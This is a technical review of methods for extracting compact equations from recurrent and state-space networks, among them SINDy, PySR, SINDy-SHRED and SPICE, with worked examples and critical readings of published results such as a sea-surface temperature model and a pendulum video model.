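# Extracting compact, interpretable dynamical models from recurrent and state-space neural networks

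## Sequence networks as dynamical systems, and how sparse regression finds equations

A recurrent neural network is a neural network for data that arrive in order, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor. It takes in one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each time step to the next. That makes it a dynamical system in the mathematician's sense: a state, together with a rule that turns the present state into the next one. With h(t) for the hidden state at step t and u(t) for the input at that step,

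h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),  y(t) = G(h(t)).

F is the update rule, and the readout G turns the hidden state into an output y(t), such as a probability for each possible next word. In the simplest recurrent network, the update rule is h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U u(t) + b), where W, U and b hold the trained weights and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. With 100 hidden units, W alone contains 10,000 numbers. The weights specify the rule completely, but nobody can understand it by reading them. Research on extracting dynamical models tries to replace the rule with something readable, such as a few equations, a handful of linear pieces or a short program.

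Most networks have more elaborate update rules than this one. Gated networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), compute numbers between 0 and 1 at each step that set how much of the old state survives and how much new content replaces it. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, found that even GRUs with very few units can produce stable oscillations, several coexisting resting states, and trajectories that leave an unstable resting point and return to it. State-space layers have a simpler update rule. Their hidden state follows a linear recurrence, h(t) = A h(t−1) + B u(t) with output C h(t), and the nonlinearity sits between the layers. The coefficients are fixed after training in the S4 layer but vary with the current input in Mamba.

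### Compactness, fidelity and accuracy

One can measure how compact a model is by counting the terms in its equations, its state variables or, for a piecewise-linear model, the regions with different linear formulas. Reducing one count can increase another. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, discuss a standard model of the wake behind a cylinder in a flow. It has three variables, x, y and z, and nine terms, none above second degree. Because z quickly settles to x² + y², one can substitute that expression for z, leaving two variables and eight terms, some of them cubic. This smaller model holds only once the flow has settled. Brunton and colleagues' method returned it when given simulated data from the settled flow alone.

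An analyst can look for equations after training or during it. In post-hoc extraction, the analyst runs the trained network, records its hidden states and fits equations to them. In joint training, the training loss includes a term that penalises hidden states for departing from the equations. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, describe the best-known version of joint training, an autoencoder (a network that compresses data to a few numbers and reconstructs them) that learns the compression and the equations together. Post-hoc extraction has the advantage of describing the network somebody actually uses, but that network's hidden state may have no short equation at all. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) adds that a purely static compression gives no information about how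 the compressed variables evolve, so a later fit has to supply the dynamics from scratch.

An extracted model can be judged by its fidelity, which is its agreement with the network, or by its accuracy, which is its agreement with the data, and the two are easily confused. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), a study of finite automata extracted from trained recurrent networks, scores them separately. If there are only two labels, the network labels 90% of strings correctly, and the automaton agrees with the network on 90%, then the automaton's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 100% when the automaton disagrees with the network on exactly the strings the network mislabels.

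An extracted model can also match the network closely but misdescribe the data. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) reports tests on simulated neural recordings with known chaotic dynamics. The larger recurrent networks relied on dynamical features that the data did not contain. A perfect extraction from such a network would reproduce those features, so it would be a mistake to read the equations as a description of the brain.

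### Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics

The most common tool for finding the equations is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton and colleagues introduced for measured data from physical systems. It starts from a matrix X that records the state at m moments, with one row per moment and one column for each of the n state variables. A second matrix of the same shape holds what the equations must predict, either the rate of change at each moment or the next state. Physical measurements seldom include the rate of change, and estimating it by numerical differentiation is a major difficulty. Recurrent networks update in discrete steps, so the next state is already recorded.

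The analyst then chooses a function library, a list of p candidate terms such as 1, x, x² and sin x, and evaluates every term at every recorded state. That gives a matrix Θ(X) with m rows and p columns. SINDy looks for coefficients Ξ such that

Ẋ ≈ Θ(X) Ξ,  or, in steps,  X_next ≈ Θ(X) Ξ,

where each column of Ξ contains one equation and most entries are zero. The equations may be as nonlinear as the library allows, but the unknown coefficients enter linearly, so ordinary least squares can find them. A network's inputs need no new machinery: the library simply gains columns for u and for products of u with the state, as Li and colleagues show for systems under external control.

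Least squares on its own almost never sets a coefficient to exactly zero. Brunton and colleagues considered the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, but it can be slow on very large data sets. Their alternative, thresholded least squares, fits all the terms, removes those with coefficients smaller in magnitude than a cutoff λ, and refits the rest, repeating the last two steps until no more terms are removed.

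A single hidden unit is enough to see it work. Let the unit have no input, and let its true change per step be

h(t+1) − h(t) = 0.1(h − h³).

The unit rests at −1, 0 and 1. It drifts up to 1 if it starts just above 0 and down to −1 if it starts just below, so it can store one bit. The library of candidate terms is 1, h, h² and h³. The six observations below are invented for illustration. They deviate from the true rule by up to 0.0045, as they might if other units weakly influenced this one.

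| State h | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change | 0 | −0.0375 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0 | −0.1875 |
| Recorded change | 0.004 | −0.040 | −0.003 | 0.042 | 0.002 | −0.190 |

With λ = 0.02, the coefficients develop as follows (again illustrative, computed from the six points).

| Step | 1 | h | h² | h³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | −0.0016 | 0.1068 | 0.0054 | −0.1070 |
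| Deletion | 0 | 0.1068 | 0 | −0.1070 |
| Refit | 0 | 0.1032 | 0 | −0.1024 |
| True rule | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The refit matters because the two genuine coefficients had shifted in the first fit to compensate for the two spurious ones. No coefficient in the third row falls below 0.02, so the procedure stops. The recovered rule has its outer resting points at about ±1.004.

The result depends on the cutoff λ. A value of 0.001 would have kept all four terms, and 0.12 would have deleted them all. Brunton and colleagues choose λ using held-out data and by looking for the bend in the curve of accuracy against number of terms. The result also depends, less obviously, on the scale of the state. If someone records g = 10h instead of h, the same rule becomes 0.1g − 0.001g³, and a cutoff of 0.02 deletes the cubic term, leaving a unit that grows for ever. Li and colleagues recommend normalising the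 library columns when their magnitudes differ a lot. This is important for hidden states, which have no natural unit of measurement.

SINDy can be very precise on clean data. Brunton and colleagues simulated the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations with seven terms in total, and gave SINDy a library of all 56 polynomial terms up to fifth degree. It identified the correct seven and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03% of the true values. However, it was given the three correct variables, which are not known in advance for a trained network. A network with 100 hidden units also has 176,851 polynomial terms up to third degree, so an analyst normally has to compress the hidden state before fitting anything.

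A library can fail by having too few terms or too many. If a needed term is missing, no solver can recover it. *PySINDy* (de Silva, Champion and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the standard software package, describes the usual symptom as many active terms, with weights of very different sizes, and a poor fit. Adding terms can also cause problems, because the columns can become too similar to one another. Brunton and colleagues found this with a linear system of three variables. SINDy identified it with polynomials up to second or third degree, but fourth- and fifth-degree terms made the answer ambiguous, because powers of one decaying exponential can approximate another. Exact conditions for correct recovery exist, and they restrict both the library and the data.

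### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches over whole formulas instead of choosing from a list of candidate terms, so it can find a term like sin(x + z) that nobody thought of beforehand. The usual tool is PySR, which *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes in detail. PySR stores each formula as a tree of operators, variables and constants, and by default it evolves 40 populations of 1,000 trees. At each step it draws a small random group from a population, usually picks the group's fittest member, and makes an altered copy, for instance by changing an operator or swapping a branch with another tree. The copy replaces the oldest member of the population, which keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of formula. From time to time, PySR also simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants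 with a numerical optimiser.

PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. By default, complexity is the number of nodes in the formula's expression tree, so 0.1·(h − h·h·h) has a complexity of nine. Plotted as error against complexity, the returned formulas form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Every formula on the true front is the best of its size, so the front alone does not determine which one to report, as *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) points out.

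PySR therefore has selection rules. Its score measures how fast the logarithm of the error falls as complexity rises. Its "best" rule, which *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes, selects the formula with the highest score among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. Selecting by score alone can give a different formula, so it helps to know which rule produced a published equation. The two rules differ on the six invented points above. Counting terms as complexity, the squared error is 0.0096 for h³ alone, 0.000046 for h and h³ together, and 0.0000097 for all four terms. The true pair has the highest score, since adding the second term cuts the error about 210-fold. But its error is 4.7 times the lowest, so the "best" rule excludes it and selects all four terms. Six points are too few for four coefficients, and with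 thousands of points and random errors the gap between the pair's error and the four-term error would almost close.

Brunton and colleagues object that symbolic regression takes a lot of computation, scales badly to large systems and overfits unless used carefully. Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *AutoSINDY*, add that it treats each state variable separately and can produce formulas that become unstable when run forward in time. They combine symbolic regression with SINDy. PySR proposes terms from random subsets of the data, a filter removes near-duplicates, and a form of SINDy selects from the remaining terms. In their own tests on six simulated systems, with noise of up to 20%, the equations predicted an unseen trajectory almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) in 89.7% of trials, compared with at most 45.0% for the other methods they tested. None of the six systems had more than three state variables,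 and none was a trained network, so it remains unclear how well the method works on hidden states.

### Why hidden-state equations are not unique

Both methods take the coordinates of the state as given. That is often fair for a physical system, where somebody decided to measure a voltage or an angle. The coordinates of a hidden state come out of random initial weights and whatever training did to them. Let φ be any invertible change of coordinates, and write g = φ(h). Then

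g(t+1) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(g(t)), u(t))),  y(t) = G(φ⁻¹(g(t))),

and this system gives exactly the same outputs as the original for every input sequence. No test on inputs and outputs can tell the two apart.

For linear state-space layers, it is a textbook lemma that an invertible change of hidden coordinates leaves the output unchanged. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) includes the short proof, which replaces (A, B, C) with (PAP⁻¹, PB, CP⁻¹) for any invertible matrix P and shows that the factors P and P⁻¹ cancel. The change of coordinates does not preserve sparsity, however. Suppose a layer has two independent fading memories, so that A has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns A into a full matrix, with 0.7 on the diagonal and entries of size 0.2 off it, which hides the fact that the memories are independent.

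In the linear case, one can search for the P that restores it. The search is harder with input-dependent coefficients because a single change of coordinates must work for all the transition matrices. According to *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026), this requires each matrix to be diagonalisable and every pair to commute.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates do more damage. Consider the simplest decaying system, dx/dt = −x, and describe it by y = x + x³. The change is invertible, because the slope 1 + 3x² is always positive. By the chain rule,

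dy/dt = (1 + 3x²)(−x) = −x − 3x³.

Since x³ = y − x, the right-hand side equals 2x − 3y. To finish, one has to express x through y, which means solving the cubic x³ + x = y:

x(y) = ∛(y/2 + √(y²/4 + 1/27)) + ∛(y/2 − √(y²/4 + 1/27)).

So dy/dt = 2x(y) − 3y. The right-hand side is not a polynomial in y, because x(y) grows like the cube root of y for large y, and no polynomial does that. One term with one coefficient has become an expression that no finite polynomial library contains. Near zero, its series is −y − 2y³ + 6y⁵ − …, and SINDy with a polynomial library would find the first few terms. The series converges only for |y| below about 0.385. At y = 2 the true rate is −4, while the first two terms give −18.

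Li and colleagues give the more familiar example of a pendulum. Video tracking gives its horizontal and vertical position, and a model in those coordinates has to learn the geometry of the circle along with the physics. The law is a single sine when written in terms of the angle. They advise converting to the natural coordinates first whenever one knows them, but nobody knows them for a hidden state.

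This makes two extracted models hard to compare. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) notes that one method, run with two random seeds, can learn the right dynamics both times but in coordinates that look very different. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, train a further network to find a smooth change of coordinates that lines up one system's trajectories with the other's. They can then compare features that no smooth change of coordinates removes, such as the number and type of resting points and cycles. In the example above, x and y both have one resting point, at zero, and both approach it at rate 1. Such features are safer conclusions to draw from an extracted equation than the presence of a particular cubic term. Failing to find a short equation is also only weak evidence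 that the dynamics are complex, since they may be simple in coordinates that nobody tried. Joint training exists largely to avoid this problem, by making the network learn coordinates in which a short equation holds.

### Measurement noise and process noise

In this literature, "noise" can mean measurement noise or process noise. Measurement noise is an error in the record. The system follows x(t+1) = f(x(t)), but the observer records x(t) + ε(t), and the error does not affect later states. Process noise enters the dynamics, x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + η(t), so the system continues from the disturbed state. Suppose the one-bit unit is again at rest at h = 1. A measurement error of 0.1 produces one wrong reading, and the next reading is 1 again. A process disturbance of 0.1 moves the unit to 1.1, after which it goes to about 1.077 and returns gradually toward 1 over the following steps.

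Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on simulated data with each kind of noise. They disturbed the logistic map, x(t+1) = μx(t)(1 − x(t)), with random forcing at every step, and SINDy returned coefficients of 0.9993 and −0.9989 where the true values were 1 and −1. For a two-variable oscillator, they added sensor noise to the recorded trajectories. SINDy again found the correct terms, but the cubic coefficients were off by almost 8%. The systems and noise levels differ, so these results do not show which kind of noise is more harmful. In general, though, sensor noise corrupts both the library columns and the quantity to predict, whereas random forcing adds no error to the recorded state.

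An analyst can copy a trained network's hidden states directly from memory, so the recorded states have essentially no measurement noise. Noise in the training data has its effect earlier, when the weights are learned. An ordinary trained network also has no process noise, since the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The extracted model may still need process noise, because a model that replaces 100 hidden units with three equations, for example, leaves out most of the state, and the effect of the missing part can look random when only three variables are tracked.

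## Sensor fields and video: equations trained together with a recurrent network

SINDy-SHRED is the fullest example of joint training with a recurrent network. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder Networks* (Gao, Williams and Kutz, 2025) builds it on the shallow recurrent decoder (SHRED), an earlier network that reconstructs a whole field, such as ocean surface temperature, from a few sensors. A GRU reads the recent history of the sensor readings, and a small feedforward network, the decoder, estimates the field from the GRU's hidden state. If disturbances travel through the field, past readings at one place contain information about other places, so the history makes up for the missing sensors.

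SHRED needs new sensor readings at every step, and its training doesn't make the hidden state follow a simple rule. Gao and colleagues add a sparse differential equation and train the network to produce hidden states that obey it. A short stretch of sensor data sets the starting state. The equation can then predict later states without more readings, and the decoder turns each predicted state into a predicted field.

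### How the network and the equation train together

Let z(t) be the hidden state, X(t) the true field and D the decoder. Training minimises the sum, over all time steps, of

‖X(t+1) − D(z(t+1))‖² + Σ_b ‖z(t+1) − ẑ_b(t+1)‖² + λ‖Ξ‖₀.

The reconstruction term, on the left, keeps the hidden state informative about the field. In the consistency term, ẑ_b(t+1) is the state that candidate equation b predicts from z(t). Minimising this term moves the hidden states towards the equations' trajectories while adjusting the equations to the hidden states. The sparsity term counts the nonzero coefficients.

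The method computes ẑ_b(t+1) from z(t) by taking k small Euler steps of length h, each of which replaces z with z + hΘ(z)Ξ_b. The steps must be small because an Euler step moves in a straight line along the current direction, which pushes a rotating point slightly outwards. For a pure annual cycle, one Euler step a week would inflate the amplitude by about 46% a year. Gao and colleagues take ten steps a week for their ocean data, which reduces the inflation to about 4% a year.

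This design avoids a weakness of the SINDy autoencoder, which Champion, Lusch, Kutz and Brunton introduced in 2019. The autoencoder has to match the rate of change of its compressed state, which it computes from the network's weights and the rate of change of the raw measurements. Gao and colleagues report that this makes training unstable and sensitive to noise. Their design compares successive hidden states, so it needs no derivatives. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, from 2026, keeps the autoencoder design and addresses its sensitivity to noise.

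Gradient descent cannot reduce a count of nonzero coefficients, because the count does not change smoothly. The method therefore shrinks all coefficients a little throughout training and prunes periodically. In the ocean experiment, ten candidate equations train together, with cutoffs spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0. Every 100 passes through the data, each candidate loses the coefficients below its cutoff. Candidates with low cutoffs can keep most of the library, while those with high cutoffs may lose every term, so the hidden state is never tied to a single early guess that could be bad.

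Gao and colleagues kept the GRU and gradually aligned it with a sparse equation during training. They rejected two simpler approaches. The first was to train SHRED normally and fit an equation afterwards, but hidden coordinates are not unique, so training on reconstruction alone may produce coordinates in which no short equation holds. The second was to replace the GRU with the sparse equation from the start. This would guarantee a readable rule, but the hidden state might lose information that the decoder needs.

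Later work from the same group narrows the objection to fitting the dynamics after training. Williams, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states*, trained SHRED on reconstruction alone. They then fitted an echo state network, a large random recurrent network in which only the linear readout is trained, to advance the hidden state. For a standard chaotic equation, with sensors on 25 of 128 state components, the combination reproduced the leading Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. So a SHRED hidden state can support good dynamics without any equation penalty. However, it may lack a short description, and an echo state network does not provide one.

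The sparse equation also describes only the paths that the GRU's hidden state takes when the sensors measure this particular system. The GRU computes its state from incoming readings, while the equation takes no input, so it does not replace the GRU's update rule or predict how the GRU would respond to arbitrary readings.

### Equations from video

For the pendulum experiment, Gao and colleagues filmed a rod swinging on a nail for 14 seconds and shrank each frame to 24 by 27 pixels. The network saw 100 of the 648 pixels and had a single hidden variable z. The resulting equation was

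z̈ = 0.17ż² − 0.06ż³ − 10.87 sin(z) + 0.48 sin(ż).

The term in sin(z) is the textbook pendulum law, found without anyone supplying the angle. Gao and colleagues interpret the other three terms as complicated friction at the nail, but the signs do not support that reading. Near rest, sin(ż) is almost equal to ż, so the last term pushes in the direction of motion and amplifies small swings. The cubic term overcomes it only at speeds above about 1.95. The ż² term always pushes the same way, so it removes energy on one half of a swing and returns about as much on the other. A pendulum that followed the printed equation would therefore never stop. The equation may still fit the 14-second recording well, since the pendulum may spend little of that time moving slowly.

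Gao and colleagues give pruning cutoffs between 0.4 and 4.0 for this experiment, yet two of the printed coefficients are 0.17 and 0.06. In their model of atmospheric ozone, all nine coefficients are below the lowest cutoff. These equations may come from a further fit after training, or the coefficients may be stated in different time units. The 2025 text does not explain the mismatch, so the exact procedure that selected the terms is unclear.

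The pendulum model forecast well over long horizons. Gao, Williams and Kutz (2026) published a revised version of the paper under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with additional comparisons. The table gives the mean squared pixel error for five of the eight methods.

| Method | Parameters | Training time | Frames 0–100 | Frames 100–200 | Frames 200–275 | Total |
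|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy-SHRED | 44,000 | 17 min | 0.0170 | 0.0094 | 0.0053 | 0.0105 |
| PredRNN | 444,000 | 178 min | 0.0102 | 0.0179 | 0.0169 | 0.0148 |
| ConvLSTM | 260,000 | 100 min | 0.0092 | 0.0186 | 0.0199 | 0.0155 |
| SINDy autoencoder | 200,000 | 6 min | 0.0169 | 0.0151 | 0.0152 | 0.0158 |
| SHRED | 240,000 | 8 min | 0.0124 | 0.0208 | 0.0283 | 0.0166 |

PredRNN and ConvLSTM, two recurrent networks designed for predicting video, were clearly more accurate than SINDy-SHRED over the first 100 frames, where ConvLSTM's error was little more than half of SINDy-SHRED's. PredRNN's forecast collapsed to an average frame after about 120 frames, whereas SINDy-SHRED's continued to show the pendulum swinging. The paper's claim that SINDy-SHRED is best on all metrics of interest with minimal training time is therefore too strong. The totals for SINDy-SHRED and SHRED differ somewhat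 from the averages over all 275 frames, which are 0.0110 and 0.0198, but SINDy-SHRED still has the lower error. These results come from a single video of one pendulum.

Koopman-SHRED is the variant that allows only linear terms. It is named after the Koopman operator, which describes any dynamical system linearly by tracking functions of its state, usually infinitely many. In practice, a model tracks only a few, which may not be enough. A linear model is useful because its eigenvalues give its growth rates and frequencies. A pendulum is hard to model this way because its frequency depends on how widely it swings, while a fixed matrix has fixed frequencies. *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics* (Lusch, Kutz and Brunton, 2018) had handled such cases by letting an auxiliary network set the frequency. Gao and colleagues tried a similar addition, but Koopman-SHRED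 still lost the finer details of the pendulum video.

They also applied both variants to an 11-second video of dyed water flowing past a cylinder. SINDy-SHRED produced four nonlinear equations, with a pixel error of 0.030, and Koopman-SHRED produced six linear ones, with an error of 0.053. The nonlinear model followed two of its hidden variables closely for about seven seconds and the other two for about four. The two sets of equations are quite different, although they describe the same flow, and neither resembles the three-variable wake model discussed earlier. These differences make it safer to treat both as compact forecasting models, in coordinates that the network learned, than as new physics, which is how Gao and colleagues present them.

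### A three-equation model of the sea surface

The ocean experiment used 1,400 weekly maps of sea-surface temperature from 1992 to 2019. The network read 52 weeks of history from 250 randomly chosen locations and reconstructed the temperature at all 44,219. Its hidden state had three variables, and the library contained polynomials up to third degree. Only six linear terms survived:

ż₁ = 4.68z₂ − 2.37z₃
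ż₂ = −3.10z₁ + 3.25z₃
ż₃ = 2.72z₁ − 5.55z₂.

On the last 318 weeks, the forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.57, or a typical error of about 0.75 °C. Repeating the average year might also give a small error, because most of the variation in sea temperature at a given place is seasonal, but Gao and colleagues do not make this comparison.

The model is small enough to check by hand. In its equations, they find a cycle of about one year that decays with a half-life of 90.84 years, and a growing component with a doubling time of 45.39 years. They take the growing component to indicate a global increase in temperature.

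A linear system's behaviour depends on the eigenvalues of its coefficient matrix. Here they are one real number r, the rate of the growing component, and a complex pair −d ± iω, where d is the cycle's decay rate and ω its angular frequency. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. No variable appears in its own equation, so the diagonal is zero and

r − 2d = 0.

Because the diagonal entries are zero, the growth rate must be exactly twice the decay rate, whatever the other six coefficients are. The half-life is therefore twice the doubling time, and the two figures are not separate findings about the ocean. The cylinder model from Koopman-SHRED also has a zero diagonal, and its rates also sum to zero: two are 0.11, two are −0.01, one is −0.20 and one is zero.

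The size of r follows from the characteristic equation, which for this matrix is

λ³ + 38.99λ − 0.595 = 0.

Because the real root is tiny, its cube is negligible, and r ≈ 0.595/38.99 = 0.0153 per year. This agrees with the published rate. The number 0.595 is the determinant, and it is a small difference between two large products:

4.68 × 3.25 × 2.72 − 2.37 × 3.10 × 5.55 = 41.371 − 40.776.

Lowering the coefficient 2.72 to 2.68, a change of 1.5%, reduces the first product to 40.763 and makes the determinant slightly negative. The growing component then shrinks instead, with a half-life of about 2,000 years. Rounding alone could put each printed coefficient off by up to 0.005, which allows a doubling time anywhere from about 28 to 121 years. Gao and colleagues give no uncertainty for the coefficients, but an error of 1.5% would be small for a fit of this kind.

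The coefficients determine the period of the annual cycle well, even though they leave another physical quantity almost undetermined. The cycle's frequency depends on 38.99, which is a sum of three positive products, so no terms cancel. With the model's time unit of 52 weeks, the period is about 366 days, and changing 2.72 to 2.68 alters it by less than half a day.

Pruning makes the problem worse. The lowest cutoff in training was 0.1 per year, more than six times the growth rate. A term of −0.0153z₁ in the first equation, with matching terms in the other two, would remove the growth completely, but all ten cutoffs would delete those terms. Over a week, they would change the state by only about 0.03%, but over decades they determine whether the component grows or shrinks. A deletion shows only that a coefficient was smaller than the cutoff, so a model pruned at 0.1 per year doesn't resolve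 processes that take longer than about ten years.

The Euler steps used in training also introduce an error of this size. Solving the printed equations with ten Euler steps a week adds about 0.037 per year to the growth rate of the annual cycle, more than the cycle's decay rate of 0.0076 per year. The cycle then grows by about 3% a year, although it decays in the exact solution. The sign and size of the slow rates thus depend on numerical choices.

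The near-zero rate could also arise without any warming. The equations contain no constant terms, so a seasonal cycle around a nonzero average needs one direction in which the state barely changes to represent that average. The third component could be that direction. The 45-year doubling also applies to a hidden variable, which the decoder converts nonlinearly into degrees. The oceans have warmed, but this growth rate is not good evidence of it. Using it as evidence would require refitting the model with the diagonal terms included and reporting the spread of the eigenvalues across resampled data.

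### The "convex" loss landscape

Gao and colleagues say the method is easy to train because its loss is globally convex, meaning bowl-shaped across the whole space of weights. Their evidence is empirical. They plot the loss as they move the trained weights along random directions, and each plot shows a smooth bowl. They also sample points at random and find that all satisfy the convexity condition to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The plots cover only a few directions in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions.

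Global convexity in the strict sense is almost certainly false. Swapping two neurons in the decoder, along with their connections, leaves the network's output and its loss unchanged. If the loss were convex, the average of several equally good weight settings would be at least as good as each of them. Averaging over every ordering of a decoder layer's 350 neurons makes them all identical, so a layer with effectively one neuron would have to do just as well. Gao and colleagues' own appendix calls the loss of two-layer ReLU networks non-convex, and their decoder is a network of that type. (ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero.)

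The observation that training tends to go smoothly may still be right, but the method needs tuning. The lowest pruning cutoff ranges from 0.0001 for the cylinder to 0.4 for the pendulum. The paper's error theorems bound the forecast error of a least-squares fit when the library contains the true terms, but they do not prove that joint training finds the right hidden coordinates.

### Later versions and outside tests

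Most of the follow-up work comes from the same research group. *PySHRED* (2025) packages the method as software, and *T-SHRED* (2025) replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and builds a SINDy library into its attention mechanism. The group's project page recommends placing sensors at about 0.5% of the locations to get a stable hidden state, which qualifies the claim that a field in D dimensions needs only D + 1 sensors. According to the 2026 journal version, the method assumes that one equation applies throughout, so a system that switches between regimes violates this assumption unless somebody separates the regimes first. The original appendix reported that the model discovered for a simulated turbulent flow stopped giving robust predictions as the Reynolds number, which measures how turbulent a flow can become, increased.

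Independent tests of SINDy-SHRED are hard to find, but Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems*, tested the broader idea of joint training. Their method, FLARE, is an autoencoder that reads a short history of measurements and learns a sparse equation with external forces as inputs. They simulated three systems with known equations, so they could check the learned equations directly, which the ocean and video experiments do not allow. The network received only 64 nonlinear mixtures of the true variables.

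FLARE recovered a forced pendulum's equation directly, with nearly exact coefficients. For an oscillator with two variables and a rotating body with three, the learned equations did not match the true ones term by term until Zhu and colleagues converted the hidden variables to the physical ones with an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Even then, the match was approximate. Joint training can therefore find the right dynamics, at least in clean simulations with few variables, but still return unfamiliar coefficients. Finding the affine map required knowing the true variables, which are unknown for the sea surface.

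## Human and animal choices: equations from networks trained on behaviour

Psychologists who study learning also look for short equations that govern a hidden state. In their case the state is inside a person or an animal, and the experimenter records only the subject's choices and the rewards that followed.

In the two-armed bandit task, a standard experiment of this kind, a participant repeatedly picks one of two options and receives either a reward or nothing. Each option has its own reward probability, which usually changes during the session, so the participant has to keep learning. The classic model of this learning is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It keeps a value Q for each option, an estimate of the reward that the option brings. After each choice, it moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward r:

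Q' = Q + α(r − Q).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the difference r − Q is the prediction error. A second equation, the softmax rule, turns values into choices. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))).

The sensitivity β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the participant chooses each option with equal probability, and at a very large β the participant almost always takes the option with the higher value. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 3 and both values start at 0.5. A reward for option 1 raises its value to 0.65 and the probability of choosing it again to 61%. If the next choice of option 1 is not rewarded, its value falls to 0.455 and the probability to 47%.

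These two equations form a small recurrent system with two state variables. The update can be written as Q' = (1 − α)Q + αr, a sum of two terms, which is the form that SINDy fits. Researchers have added other terms by hand, for instance to make the values of unchosen options fade (forgetting) or to favour repeating the last choice (perseveration). Networks fitted to behaviour can be used to find such terms without guessing them first.

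### SPICE

SINDy cannot fit the update directly because the data do not include Q. In *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior*, Weinhardt and colleagues (2024) therefore train a recurrent network to predict choices and use its hidden state in place of recorded Q values. They call this method SPICE (Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations).

An ordinary GRU would be a poor choice here, since its hidden coordinates have no fixed meaning. SPICE gives each memory variable a role in advance. In the network that SPICE's *Implementing Weinhardt et al. (2024)* sets out in code, each option has a reward value V and a choice value C, which tracks how habitually the participant picks it. Four small networks, or modules, compute separate parts of the update:

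- the learning rate η for the chosen option, from the reward and the option's current value
- the new reward value of the unchosen option
- the new choice value of the chosen option
- the new choice value of the unchosen option.

A fixed equation, V' = V + η(r − V), then updates the chosen option's reward value. For each option, the network multiplies V and C by their respective sensitivities and adds the products. It then passes the sums to the softmax rule.

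After training, the analyst runs the network over the recorded choices, logs each module's inputs and outputs, and fits a separate SINDy model to each module. A module has at most three inputs, so its library needs only a few terms and the analyst can skip compressing the hidden state. Human choices are noisy, and a single training run can settle on an unreliable solution, so Weinhardt and colleagues train an ensemble of networks to stabilise convergence.

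This is post-hoc extraction, but the network's design already determines much of the form of the equations. The learning rate always lies between 0 and 1, so a chosen option's value can only move towards the reward and never past it. No module receives the other option's value. If a participant's learning breaks one of these rules, SINDy cannot reveal it, whatever the library settings.

Other designs fix less of the model in advance. Disentangled recurrent networks penalise the information that flows through each hidden variable, so training determines how many variables the network uses and what each one depends on. In *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025), a network computes how much an animal's decision policy changes after each trial. A recurrent version lets that change depend on earlier trials too. The method recovered known rules in simulation before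 it was applied to mice learning a new task.

Most reinforcement-learning models assume that the same few numbers summarise past rewards and drive the next choice. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question that assumption using models that combine neural networks with a cognitive model. If they are right, a single V per option is too small a memory, and even a correct equation for V would describe the person incompletely.

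Weinhardt and colleagues recovered several known models from simulated choices in the two-armed bandit task. *Discovering the Rescorla-Wagner Model*, a tutorial in the software's documentation, shows one such test in full. It simulates a participant with α = 0.3 and β = 3 for 100 sessions of 100 trials, trains a simpler SPICE network on the 10,000 choices, and SPICE returns

V' = −0.411 + 0.682V + 0.887r.

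The true rule is Q' = 0.7Q + 0.3r. The recovered equation has a reward coefficient about three times too large and a constant that the true rule lacks. It is still close to correct, because choices determine neither the coefficient nor the constant.

### What choices leave undetermined

The softmax rule contains β and the values only through the product β(Q₁ − Q₂). Doubling all values and halving β leaves every choice probability as it was. In the new units V = 2Q, the update is V' = 0.7V + 0.6r, so the pair of coefficients changes from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.6) without any change in behaviour. In general, V = cQ gives

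V' = (1 − α)V + cαr.

The tutorial's network has no separate β, so it can match the participant only by making its values three times as large. The expected coefficients are then 0.7 and 0.9, and SPICE found 0.682 and 0.887. The learning rate should be read from the coefficient on V, because that coefficient does not depend on the scale of the values.

Choices do not fix the zero point either. Adding the same number b to both values leaves their difference alone, and the update gains a constant:

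V' = (1 − α)V + cαr + αb.

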